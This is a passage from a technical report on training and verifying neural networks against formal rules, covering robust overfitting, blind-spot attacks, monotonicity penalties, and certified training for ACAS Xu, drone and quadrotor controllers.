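In ordinary deep learning, people often train for as long as they can because doing so rarely hurts test performance. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training does hurt test performance under attack. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm, the error on test images under PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after a scheduled cut in the size of the training steps. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, even though the loss on attacked training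 images kept falling. The same happened on three other datasets, including ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where the error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

Rice and colleagues called this *robust overfitting*. They countered it by stopping training early, and none of the regularisation and data augmentation methods they tried did better when training ran to the end. Early stopping alone let plain PGD training match the results of most newer algorithms. They chose the stopping point using the test set, so the lowest errors are slightly optimistic. The problem persists in *LipNeXt* (2026), which trains very large networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound. It reports that beyond a certain network size, ordinary accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell, and it adds generated images to counter this.

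To test the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The networks had a built-in Lipschitz bound, which provides a proof for each ball. Each time the subset was halved, the number of passes was doubled to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy on test images by about 5 percentage points. With all 50,000 images, one of these networks had a certified accuracy of 93% on the training set and 62% on the test set. A standard network had ordinary accuracies of 100% and 94% on the same two sets.

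They also checked other explanations for the low test figure. More computation without more data helped much less. The networks had enough capacity, since one of them provably classified almost every training image correctly throughout a ball of radius 1 around it, seven times the usual radius. The special architecture didn't explain the figure either, since a single architecture reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one setting of the loss and 61.7% certified accuracy with another, although no setting did well on both.

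The gain of 5 points per doubling cannot continue indefinitely, because the curve has to flatten before 100%, as it did on MNIST. A million generated images is twenty times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, or a little over four doublings, which at that rate should raise 62% to about 84%. But when Prach and Lampert trained on up to a million such images without enlarging their networks, the gains tailed off. The best result they cite for a network of this kind is 78.1%, from a group that added a million carefully filtered images and tuned the whole training process. Generated images may help less than real ones.

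For empirical robustness, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) went much further in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using 300 million different generated images. Their best network correctly classified 93.68% of CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. It still ranked first in April 2026 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such results.

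*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an extra operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and for a while the modified network appeared to be more robust than the original. The paper reports 78.21% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. RobustBench lists the modified network at 75.28% under AutoAttack, but at only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the extra operation, which is slightly below the original.

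Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to see how robustness depends on network size and on the number and quality of images. They predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. They also predict that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. These are extrapolations for existing training methods, and a better method could change them.

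Invalid images account for some of the missing 10%. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced something that looked like another class. Assuming that people would get all the other attacked images right, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's own accuracy rises to 79.49%. The rule is wrong around those 727 images, because a network that satisfied it there would disagree with human judgement.

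These measurements concern classification robustness and may not carry over to other rules. Flinkow and colleagues note that training for one kind of robustness does not necessarily produce another. A limit on output change compares two outputs of the network and never uses the correct answer, so unlabelled images work as well as labelled ones for training on it, and they are usually much easier to collect. Measuring the gap for such a rule requires running the same check on training and test points. The MNIST network trained by Flinkow and colleagues achieved 92.38% under PGD, but this is a test figure, and the gap can't be calculated without the matching training figure.

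### What can a perfect test result prove?

Suppose a verifier proves the rule around every one of 10,000 independent test points. If the rule fails around a fraction p of all points from the source, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

If the failure rate were above 0.03%, a perfect result on 10,000 points would happen less than one time in twenty. In this sense, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. When none of n points fail, the limit is roughly 3/n. Casadio and colleagues proved standard robustness around 200 Fashion-MNIST images, which limits the failure rate to about 1.5% if the images were a random sample.

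The calculation is valid only if nobody used the same test points to choose the network. If someone used them to pick the best of 100 saved versions, that version may have done well by chance, and a simple correction for this raises the limit to about 0.08%. Counting every ball left undecided by a timeout as a failure keeps the bound valid, and 100 such balls out of 10,000 would give a limit of about 1.2%.

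The proof covers every point inside each of the 10,000 balls with certainty. For everything else, the result only limits how often a random draw from the source will be a point whose ball breaks the rule. A system that receives a million inputs a day from this source could still get 300 whose balls break the rule. These failures may also all be of one kind. If one image in 10,000 shows a digit in an unusual style, there is a 37% chance that the test set contains none, and the network could then fail on every such digit without affecting the result.

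If PGD replaces the verifier, the 0.03% applies to how often PGD would find a violation at new points, which can be much lower than how often violations exist. For the product fuzzy logic networks described earlier, PGD found a violation in only about one in 17 of the balls where the rule failed. At that detection rate, 10,000 failed searches would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 0.5%, and without a verifier the detection rate would be unknown. A larger test set would not help, because the same search would miss the same kinds of violation.

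The bound on the failure rate also no longer holds when the inputs come from a different source. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common as before, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high, or 0.3%. Without a restriction like this, the old test set gives no bound, since the new source might consist mostly of the rare inputs where the network fails. The proofs cover an attacker who alters a randomly drawn image by up to ε, but an attacker who can also choose the starting image can search for the remaining 0.03% and use only those.

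## What happens at inputs far from the training data?

An input can be far from the training data and still be ordinary. A handwritten digit photographed in poor light may differ from every training image, yet people read it easily. An image with randomly chosen pixel values is almost always noise. Ordinary inputs are harder to tell from meaningless ones in tabular data, because a random combination of income, debt and age could describe a real loan applicant. Researchers have tested networks on recognisable images mainly with adversarial attacks, and at arbitrary points of the domain mainly with penalties for breaking monotonicity.

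### Distance from the training set

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, asked whether robust training fails more often on test images that lie farther from the training set. Pixel distance is a poor guide to how alike two images are, so they measured distance between a network's internal features. Let h(x) be the vector of numbers that a late layer of a trained network produces for image x. The distance from x to the training set is then

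D(x) = ⅕ Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

where the sum runs over the five training images whose features are closest to those of x.

They attacked adversarially trained networks on correctly classified test images and grouped the images by D. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, the attack tended to succeed more often in groups with larger D. On the first three datasets, the trend was the same whether h came from a robust network or an ordinary one. A small CIFAR-10 network trained with certified bounds behaved similarly.

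The correlation doesn't show that distance causes the failures, because unusual images are often hard too, and a network may classify them correctly by such a small margin that a weak attack is enough. The comparison between datasets is also weak evidence, since it covers only three datasets, each with its own attack radius. The attack succeeded on 6.4% of Fashion-MNIST images, 9.7% of MNIST images and 37.9% of CIFAR-10 images, and an estimate of how much the training and test features differed rose in the same order. But the average distance from test images to the training set is larger for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST.

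Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training could not scale to complex images, because no practical amount of data would cover all the sparsely sampled regions, which they called *blind spots*. This was too pessimistic for CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues later reached 73.71% accuracy under attack, although they needed 300 million generated images.

### A small change of contrast

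Their most striking experiment needed no search for unusual images. They took the MNIST test set, reduced the contrast slightly, in some cases brightened the result, and attacked the new images. The network was an adversarially trained one with ε = 0.3. Since lower contrast makes a given perturbation relatively larger, they also counted successes within a proportionally smaller radius. Here are eight of their thirteen results, with pixel values converted to the scale from 0 to 1:

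| Black and white become | Accuracy without attack (%) | Attack radius | Brightest a black pixel can get | Attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (original) | 98.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 98.3 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 98.4 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 98.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20 |
| 0.15 and 0.85 | 98.4 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45 |
| 0.10 and 1.00 | 98.5 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50 |
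| 0.10 and 1.00 | 98.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65 |
| 0.30 and 1.00 | 98.1 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95 |

Accuracy barely changes, but robustness almost disappears. The fourth column, which adds the new black level to the attack radius, suggests why. Across all thirteen results, the success rate never falls as this sum increases.

Changing black to 0.05 and white to 0.95 moves no pixel by more than 0.05, so the altered image is well inside the ball of radius 0.3 around the original. Unsurprisingly, the network still classifies it correctly. A ball of radius 0.25 around the altered image would also lie inside the original's ball, so any violation there would count against the original image too. The attack succeeds just outside the original's ball, at distances between 0.30 and 0.35 from the original image. Robust training had covered background pixels up to a brightness of 0.3, and the protection ended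 within a few hundredths of that limit.

So the experiment is better evidence about inputs just outside the balls than about remote ones. Zhang and colleagues found that D could not reliably detect the change. For the images with black at 0.15 and white at 0.85, the distances to the training set were distributed almost exactly as before, so a monitor that raised an alarm at large D would have missed nearly all of them. Yet an attack with radius 0.3 succeeded on 98.60% of these images.

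Certified training did not prevent the problem. Wong and Kolter had trained an MNIST network with provable bounds for ε = 0.1, and the attack succeeded on 2.15% of the original test images. When black was changed to 0.1 and white was left at 1, the attack succeeded on 86.35%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.4%. The proofs from training remain valid, but they cover only balls around the training images.

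### Lighting in later experiments

In *GC-ART*, Huang and Huang (2026) measured accuracy under lighting changes without an attacker. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on photographs that they randomly darkened by up to half. Their baseline network classified 92.23% of unaltered test images correctly. When they cut the contrast to between 40% and 5% of its original level, average accuracy fell to 46.27%. A network cannot be robustly correct around an image it misclassifies, so its certified accuracy on those images cannot exceed 46.27% at any radius.

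This failure differs from the one on MNIST, where accuracy held up and only robustness collapsed, so it leaves open whether robust networks trained on hundreds of millions of images still have a sharp drop just beyond ε. Attacking such a network on slightly rescaled test images would test this directly with little compute.

Huang and Huang also tried histogram equalisation, which spreads each image's brightness values evenly over the available range. Using it in both training and testing raised accuracy on the low-contrast images to 89.12%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2.4 points. Restoring the contrast should also help with the digits. If black is at 0.1 and white at 1, stretching the range back to 0 and 1 turns a ball of radius 0.27 into the ball of radius 0.3 around the original image. The attack succeeds on 82.50% of the balls before the stretch and would succeed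 on 9.70% after it. However, a real system would have to estimate the black level from an image that the attacker has already altered.

### Penalties at training points, random points and mixtures

For arbitrary points of the domain, the best evidence comes from monotonicity. Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Not Too Close and Not Too Far*, trained networks with the usual prediction loss plus a large multiple of

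Ω = E [ Σ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)² ]

The sum runs over the inputs in which f should be monotonic. Each term is zero if the slope is non-negative and grows with the square of the slope if it is negative. The average E can be taken over any distribution of points, and the paper compared three. One penalty used the training examples, another used points drawn uniformly from the whole domain, and the last used random mixtures of pairs, λx + (1 − λ)x′, with λ drawn between 0 and 1. About half of these pairs combined a training example with a random point, and the rest were split evenly between pairs of training examples and pairs of random points.

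They counted a violation wherever the slope was negative in at least one of the monotonic inputs. These are average violation rates, in per cent, over repeated training runs:

| Dataset | Where checked | No penalty | Random points | Training points | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 13 inputs | Random points | 55.45 | 0.01 | 6.41 | 0.00 |
| | Test data | 92.84 | 2.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
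| Loans, 33 inputs | Random points | 99.11 | 0.00 | 14.47 | 0.00 |
| | Test data | 100.00 | 6.94 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Blog posts, 280 inputs | Random points | 76.17 | 0.05 | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| | Test data | 76.29 | 78.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each penalty works best where training applied it. The difference is most extreme on the blog data, where the penalty at random points cut violations at such points to 0.05% but did not reduce them on real blog posts, 79% of which still violated monotonicity. Testing that network only at points sampled uniformly from the domain would make it look almost perfectly monotonic.

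High-dimensional geometry explains why the two figures differ so much. In a 280-dimensional ball, the region within 90% of the radius holds only about 10⁻¹³ of the volume, so uniform samples almost always land in the outer tenth of the radius. If the data lie in the interior, random points almost never come near them. Monteiro and colleagues show that moving each random point a random fraction of the way to the centre spreads the samples out, leaving only about 10% in the outer tenth. Mixing random points with training examples similarly fills in the space between the data and the boundary. The longer paper, *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022), also concludes that the choice of penalty points determines where the property appears.

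They also tested shifted data. They used a random matrix to generate artificial data in a lower-dimensional subspace. For the test set, they moved each entry of the matrix 80% of the way to the corresponding entry of a new random matrix. Prediction errors were more than ten times as large as on unshifted data. With 100 inputs, the penalty at training points left violations at 0.36% of the shifted test points. With 500 inputs, it left violations at 5.57%, compared with 19.90% for the penalty at random points. Networks trained on mixtures stayed below 0.5% throughout.

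These results do not prove monotonicity, even where the table shows 0.00%. The random check used 10,000 points, so by the calculation for perfect test results, the violation rate under uniform sampling could still be about 0.03%. The check does not bound the rate under other distributions. The experiments also did not search for the worst point, and for robustness such searches often found violations that random samples had missed.

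### Does a zero penalty rule out violations?

The argument in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Seow, 2026) seems to turn a penalty into a global guarantee. A catastrophe bond stops paying its investors if disaster losses reach a set threshold, so its price should fall as disasters become more frequent and rise with the threshold. The price should also fall as interest rates rise. Seow proves that the true price in his model obeys all three rules, and proposes training a network with a penalty on slopes of the wrong sign, averaged over a probability measure ν that gives some weight to every region of the domain.

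Take a rule that requires non-negative slopes, and suppose that the slope at some point is −s, with s positive. If the slope varies continuously, it stays below −s/2 throughout a small ball around that point. The measure ν gives this ball some probability p > 0, so the average penalty is at least

p · s/2 > 0

A penalty of exactly zero therefore means that no violation exists anywhere. This holds even though the slope of a ReLU network jumps where a unit switches on or off. The network is linear on each of finitely many pieces, and any full-dimensional piece with the wrong slope has positive volume, so it would make the penalty positive.

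The argument is correct for the exact average. Training replaces that average with a sum over finitely many points, which can be zero while violations remain. The sine function that fits every whole number has a slope of 2.88 at each data point, so its penalty there is zero, but the exact average of the negative part of its slope over the line is about 0.19. Drawing new random points at every step has limited benefit when violations are rare. If they occupy one millionth of ν, a batch of 1,024 points misses them all 99.9% of the time.

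A small exact average doesn't guarantee monotonicity either. The average can be 10⁻⁶ when the slope is −1 on a millionth of the domain, and in a high-dimensional domain a region of that size can contain all the data. Seow also proves that as the weight on the penalty tends to infinity, the lowest achievable value of the penalised objective approaches the lowest loss among monotonic networks. This proof again assumes the exact average, as well as the best possible parameters for each weight, and gradient descent guarantees neither.

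Seow left training with the penalty to future work and tested only unpenalised networks. His main network learns a flexible curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Its predicted prices mostly moved in the right directions, with small wobbles that violated monotonicity, whereas a ReLU network trained on the same task looked monotonic on every curve he plotted. Several of the interest-rate curves hold the loss threshold at 5 billion dollars, below the 7 to 13 billion in the training data. At low thresholds outside that range, the curve-learning network also priced some bonds slightly above their face value of 1,000, which Seow attributes to extrapolation. The ReLU network's plots are encouraging, but a few curves are a finite sample of a domain with five inputs and can't establish that the network is monotonic throughout it.

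Even with one input, a sampled penalty can miss a violation. Huang and Huang put a small module in front of their classifier that adjusts brightness with a curve f, which should never decrease. Their ideal penalty is the integral of max(0, −f′(t)) from 0 to 1. In practice they compare f at 32 evenly spaced points and penalise any drop from one to the next, and they state plainly that this doesn't guarantee monotonicity over the whole range. Their family of curves includes, for example,

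f(x) = (1.012x² − 0.01x) / (0.001x² + 0.001x + 1)

This curve falls between 0 and about 0.005, then rises until 1. The first two grid points are 0 and 0.032, and f is higher at the second, so the penalty is zero. The drop that the grid misses is less than a hundredth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so it would do no harm. With a single input and a curve this simple, a dense grid can miss only very small violations. But an equally dense grid over the 13 inputs of the COMPAS data would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ points.

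Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, object that earlier penalties constrain only local slopes. They instead fit a straight line to the network's predictions across a batch of training examples and penalise departures from that line. But the batch contains only training examples, which differ in all their inputs at once, so a zero penalty would not establish that the network is monotonic in one input when the others are held fixed, even at the training points.

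### What a ReLU network can do between and beyond the data

Write r(z) for max(0, z), and return to training points at the whole numbers, where the output should equal the input. The function

t(x) = x − 3 [ r(x − 0.3) − 2r(x − 0.5) + r(x − 0.7) ]

is a small ReLU network. The bracket is zero up to 0.3 and again from 0.7 onwards, because the three terms cancel there. Within 0.3 of every data point, t(x) is therefore exactly x. Between 0.3 and 0.5 its slope is −2, and between 0.5 and 0.7 it is 4. Any loss that looks only inside balls of radius 0.25, whether it measures prediction error, negative slopes or the Lipschitz constant, has the same value for t as for the straight line. Minimising such a loss gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

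The network is even less constrained beyond the training data. Suppose the training points stop at 10 and the network contains the term −5r(x − 12). This unit outputs zero at every training point and throughout every ball, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is zero and training doesn't change them. At x = 12, the network's slope changes from 1 to −4. If there are no further bends, the slope stays at −4 and the error grows without limit.

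Yet the penalty at training points did cut violations at random points, from 55% to 6% on COMPAS and from 76% to 4% on the blog data. Shared weights are one likely reason. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope in input i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ vⱼ wⱼᵢ, summed over the active units j

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to unit j and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. Each unit contributes the same amount wherever it is active, and only the set of active units changes from place to place. A penalty at thousands of training points pushes thousands of overlapping sums to be non-negative, which makes a negative sum elsewhere less likely. It can still happen. If two units contribute 2 and −1 and both are active at every training point, the slope there is 1, but wherever the second is active alone, the slope is −1.

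On the blog data, the penalty at random points left real posts as bad as before, even though shared weights should carry a penalty's effect in both directions between training examples and random points. The prediction loss may explain the difference. At the training examples, it pushes the slopes towards whatever fits the data, including noise, and a penalty applied far away does little to counteract it. There is no such opposing push at random points, so a weak influence through the shared weights could be enough.

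Training also tends to favour simple functions, particularly with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. If a unit is inactive at all the training points, only decay changes its weights, so its bend gradually flattens out. The zigzag in t requires extra weight and does not improve the fit at the training points, so decay favours the straight line.

The MNIST results show that such tendencies guarantee little. With ε = 0.3, an attacker in training could brighten a black pixel to 0.3 or darken a white one to 0.7. The network had to treat the first as background and the second as ink, but the training loss did not determine where between those values it should switch from one to the other. A threshold near 0.5 would have given the rescaled digits the largest margin, but the attack succeeded on half of them when it could raise background pixels to only 0.34.

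## Can a rule be guaranteed over a whole region without reference to data?

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles for its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Property 2, described earlier, concerns a distant, much slower intruder. Its limits on the distance and the two speeds, together with the minimum and maximum of each input, define a five-dimensional hyper-rectangle. The rule covers every state inside it, whether or not a training example lies there. In each of these states, "clear of conflict" must score lower than at least one of the four turning advisories, so it is never the worst option.

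A small error can change which inputs such a rule covers. Flinkow and colleagues write the region as two vectors of limits and turn the intruder's maximum speed of 60 ft/s into a minimum, so the rule would apply to fast intruders and leave out slow ones. Wording can also change how much the rule requires. In *ART*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) describe a rule for the same kind of encounter under which the network should advise "clear of conflict". Property 2 is much weaker, because a network can satisfy it while advising a sharp turn.

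Rules like this are possible because the inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can easily write down a limit on speed, but nobody can define the pictures of a 7 by setting limits on 784 pixels.

### From a ball to a region

Replacing many small balls with one large region makes the search for violations harder. PGD has to cover far more space, and the gradient at its starting point may not lead toward a violation. If only one starting point in 1,000 leads to a violation, a search with 80 random restarts misses it 92% of the time.

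The "or" in property 2 adds a separate difficulty. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 0.1 more than each of the other four advisories. *DL2* multiplies the four violations, so its loss is 0.0001, and reducing any one violation lowers the loss at a rate of 0.001. Lin and colleagues use the smallest of the four violations, which gives a loss of 0.1 and a rate of 1.

Labels can also be missing. A point in a small ball around a training example can be given that example's label, but a state somewhere in the ACAS Xu region has no such example nearby. Property 2 doesn't need labels, since it only compares the network's own scores, but the prediction loss does. Without that loss, training could produce a network that always advises "clear of conflict", which would satisfy property 2 everywhere but never order a turn, even on a collision course.

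Bounds also become looser as the region grows. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network for a car. Its inputs are an object's relative speed v, which is positive if the object is approaching, and its direction θ. Its outputs are scores for reporting and ignoring the object. The network should never ignore an object ahead of the car that is stationary or approaching:

for every v in [0, 5] and θ in [0.5, 2.5]: y_report > y_ignore

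Before training, the network computes

q₁ = max(0, v + 0.5θ) and q₂ = max(0, v − θ)

y_report = q₁ − q₂ and y_ignore = 0.5q₁ + q₂

Interval bounds over the whole region guarantee only that y_report is at least −4.25 and y_ignore is at most 7.625, so they limit the lead of "ignore" to 11.875. The largest lead that actually occurs is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. Much of the training on the interval bound would therefore go toward correcting violations that no input in the region produces.

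### A drone controller trained on large boxes

Since the ACAS Xu training data are not public, Flinkow and colleagues tested their method on a controller for a small gliding drone, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone should glide down the line y = −x. The controller receives two velocities, the pitch angle, the rate at which it changes, and the position (x, y), and it moves the drone's centre of mass to a value between 0.181 and 0.193. There were four rules:

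1. Far above the line, the output must be at least 0.187, which pitches the drone down.
2. Close to the line and at a suitable angle, the output must lie between 0.184 and 0.19.
3. Just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output must be at most 0.187, which pitches the drone up.
4. Close to the line, the output must change by at most 0.3 times the distance from a given state.

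They trained a separate network for each rule and ran PGD for 50 steps with 80 restarts. The error columns give the typical prediction error in units of 0.0001. The network trained without any rule had an error of 3.6.

| Rule | No logical loss, random points (%) | No logical loss, PGD (%) | *DL2*, PGD (%) | Fuzzy logic, PGD (%) | *DL2*, error | Fuzzy logic, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.88 | 34.38 | 98.44 | 98.44 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
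| 2 | 23.44 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 82.81–85.94 | 10.4 | 10.8–11.2 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 92.19 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 57.81 | 0.00 | 71.88 | 93.75 | 18.5 | 21.7 |

(The ranges cover four fuzzy logics that gave different results for rule 2.)

After training with a logical loss, every rule held at all the random points, and PGD failed to find a violation in most cases. However, the prediction error was 1.8 to 6 times as large as that of the network trained without a rule. At worst, it was 18% of the controller's output range, compared with 3% without a rule. All the test percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the tests used 64 states. If so, the difference between 95.31% and 92.19% is only two states.

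These rules still depend on data. "Far above the line" should mean y ≥ 2 − x, but a hyper-rectangle needs a constant limit for each input, and this limit on y varies with x. Flinkow and colleagues therefore take x from a given state x₀, so each test state gets its own box, which is much larger than the balls around images.

As printed, the definitions also do not constrain the drone's own x. If x₀ is at x = 1, "close to the line" means that y lies between −3 and 1. The box then includes the position x = 40, y = −1, which is 39 metres above the line. Replacing y with the height above the line, h = x + y, would avoid this. "Far above" then becomes h ≥ 2, and a fixed linear layer in front of the network can recover y as h − x.

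The figures for rule 3 need particular caution. Its printed condition for moving fast is a forward velocity of at most −0.3 m/s, but the stated range for that input is 0.97 to 3.49. No state in that range meets the condition, so no network could break the rule as printed. Yet the network trained without rules was reported to break it at every random point, so the experiment must have used a different condition.

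All these results come from searches, not proofs. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify such controllers in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*. They concluded that the training methods they studied improved performance and robustness but were "limited in scope and usefulness".

### Splitting the region until the bounds suffice

To prove a rule for a whole region, we can cover the region with boxes and use bounds to prove the rule for each box. Smaller boxes have tighter bounds. In the car example, halving the range of each input gives four boxes, and the upper bound on the lead for "ignore" drops from 11.875 to 9.125. The bounds already prove the rule for some small boxes. For example, when v is between 0 and 0.625 and θ is between 2 and 2.5, y_report is at least 1 and y_ignore is below 0.94.

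Splitting alone can't finish the job, because this network really does break the rule, in 55% of the region. However small the boxes get, the worst bound stays at 6.375 or more, so the weights have to change too. *ART* alternates between the two:

1. For each box, compute bounds on the outputs and the worst violation that those bounds allow.
2. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of these violations plus the usual prediction loss.
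3. Take the boxes with the largest violations and cut each in half, along the input where a cut promises to help most.
4. Stop when the violation is zero in every box and the prediction loss is acceptable.

A zero in every box is a proof for the whole region. Starting from the network above, this took 11 rounds and 76 boxes.

Lin and colleagues also tried the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which broke at least one of the rules that applied to them. They had no training data, so they drew 10,000 training states and 5,000 test states at random and labeled them using the existing networks. The method produced provably compliant versions of all 36 faulty networks, and these versions agreed with the labels on 96.1% of test states on average. When they trained with bounds but without splitting, 94.4% of the networks were provably compliant and average agreement was 94.5%. Splitting raised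 the average training time from 58 to 69 seconds.

The agreement figures for the faulty networks are hard to interpret because some of the labels may themselves break the rules. The nine networks that already complied are a better test of how much the training reduces agreement. Each network's labels were its own original outputs, so it would have scored 100% if left alone. Training produced a proof that these networks comply, but lowered their average agreement to 96.25%.

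Lin and colleagues call their networks "correct by construction", but in this report's terms they are verified networks, because the proof holds only for the final weights and one more training step could invalidate it.

### A region for a flying machine

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, applied the same idea to controllers that should bring a machine to rest at a target state, such as a drone hovering in place. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which acts like a measure of energy: it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction, the machine must settle at the target. For a box B of possible states, the rule is

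for every x in B: if V(x) < c, then V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ lies in B

Here x′ is the next state, and κ is a positive constant. The rule's only free input is x, because the controller and the laws of motion determine x′ from x.

Training fits the controller and V together. One simple form of V is V(x) = xᵀ(aI + RᵀR)x, where the target is at 0, a is a small positive number and R is a matrix of trainable weights. This V is positive everywhere except at the target, whatever R is, so only the decrease in V and the return to B need a proof.

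The method starts with a grid of boxes and trains by minimizing an upper bound on the rule violation in each, plus a small penalty at points that PGD finds. During training, it halves the boxes where the bounds fail to prove the rule. A verifier then checks the remaining boxes, splitting them further. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with about 29 million. The bounds proved the rule in 95.6% of these, and the verifier proved it in the rest.

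The rule now holds throughout B, but it constrains only the 1% of B where V < c, a volume of 54 out of about 5,400. In the other 99%, the rule is true only because its "if" condition is false. Training could satisfy the rule by making V large almost everywhere, so Shi and colleagues add a penalty when too few random states have V < c. The 1% is not as small as it sounds, because a box with 46% of B's width in each of six dimensions would have the same volume.

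### How fast do the boxes multiply?

If a grid cuts each input's range into ten parts, it has 100 boxes with two inputs, 100 million with eight, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. Splitting only the difficult boxes avoids much of this growth, but not all of it:

| System | State dimensions | Boxes after training | Boxes the verifier then examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 68,686 | 12 |
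| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 2,286,676 | 14,196 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 3,795,905 | 17,940 |
| Vertical take-off drone | 6 | 18,977,973 | 40,603,447 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 29,015,573 | 154,390,951 |
| Quadrotor with sensor estimates | 8 | 20,448,758 | 2,745,392,253 |

The systems differ in more than dimension, so this is not a controlled comparison. The two pendulums have the same number of dimensions, yet the one with the weak motor needed 33 times as many boxes in training. Still, the number of boxes the verifier processes grows from thousands in four dimensions to billions in eight. The controllers also have only eight neurons in each hidden layer. Shi and colleagues list low dimension as a limitation of their work and suggest splitting on the network's internal values as well as its inputs.

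### Checking afterwards and retraining on counterexamples

A simpler approach is to train the network first and then give it to a verifier. In *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022), the network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. It receives the current and previous sensor readings, s and s₀, and returns a change f(s, s₀) in sideways velocity. The verifier Marabou proved that

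for all s and s₀ between −3.25 and 3.25: |f(s, s₀) + 2s − s₀| < 1.25

The limits come from the road, which extends 3 units to each side of the centre line, and from the sensor, which can be wrong by up to 0.25. If the wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, the rule implies that the car never leaves the road, so the sensor readings never leave the region that the proof covers. Few proofs about balls around training points offer a similar guarantee, because the next image can always fall outside the balls. The formula f = s₀ − 2s would satisfy the rule exactly, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the network, with over 20,000 nodes, was far larger than the problem needed.

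When verification fails, a complete verifier returns an input that breaks the rule. According to Flinkow and colleagues, a common way to combine training with verification is to add this *counterexample* to the training data, retrain and verify again.

Its record on region rules is mixed. Lin and colleagues tried it on eight ACAS Xu networks, using counterexamples from an external verifier. They stopped after 20 passes because nothing was improving. Most of the networks still violated their rules, and some had lost a lot of accuracy. Training on 5,000 random points from the regions did no better. A counterexample is a single point, so correcting the network there can leave violations nearby or create new ones elsewhere.

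For the quadrotor, the approach did succeed. Shi and colleagues compare their method with that of Yang and colleagues, who trained on counterexamples found by PGD and verified the result:

| System | Method | Training | Verification | Volume where V < c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Counterexamples | 8.1 minutes | 1.1 hours | 3.29 |
| | Splitting in training | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds | 54.39 |
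| Quadrotor with sensor estimates | Counterexamples | 7.5 minutes | 8.9 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| | Splitting in training | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Training on counterexamples removes violations but does not tighten the bounds, so the verifier has to do much more splitting later. Training on the bounds moves this work into training. Compared with training on counterexamples, it took slightly longer overall on the simpler quadrotor and less than a third of the time on the harder one, and it guaranteed a larger region on both. Its short verification times also depend on giving the verifier the boxes from training. Without them, verification of the harder quadrotor had not finished after 12 hours.

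### Output layers that cannot break the rule

All these methods have to prove something about a complicated network. But if the rule restricts the output for each input separately, a final layer can enforce it directly, without any proof about the rest of the network.

Suppose a network predicts tomorrow's lowest and highest temperatures, a and b, which must obey the rule a ≤ b. A *projection* layer replaces any forbidden pair with the nearest allowed one, so if a > b, it sets both to (a + b)/2. The raw output (7, 3) becomes (5, 5). A *correction* that needs less computation keeps a and raises b to a, which gives (7, 7). Both methods guarantee by construction that the final output obeys the rule for every input and every setting of the weights.

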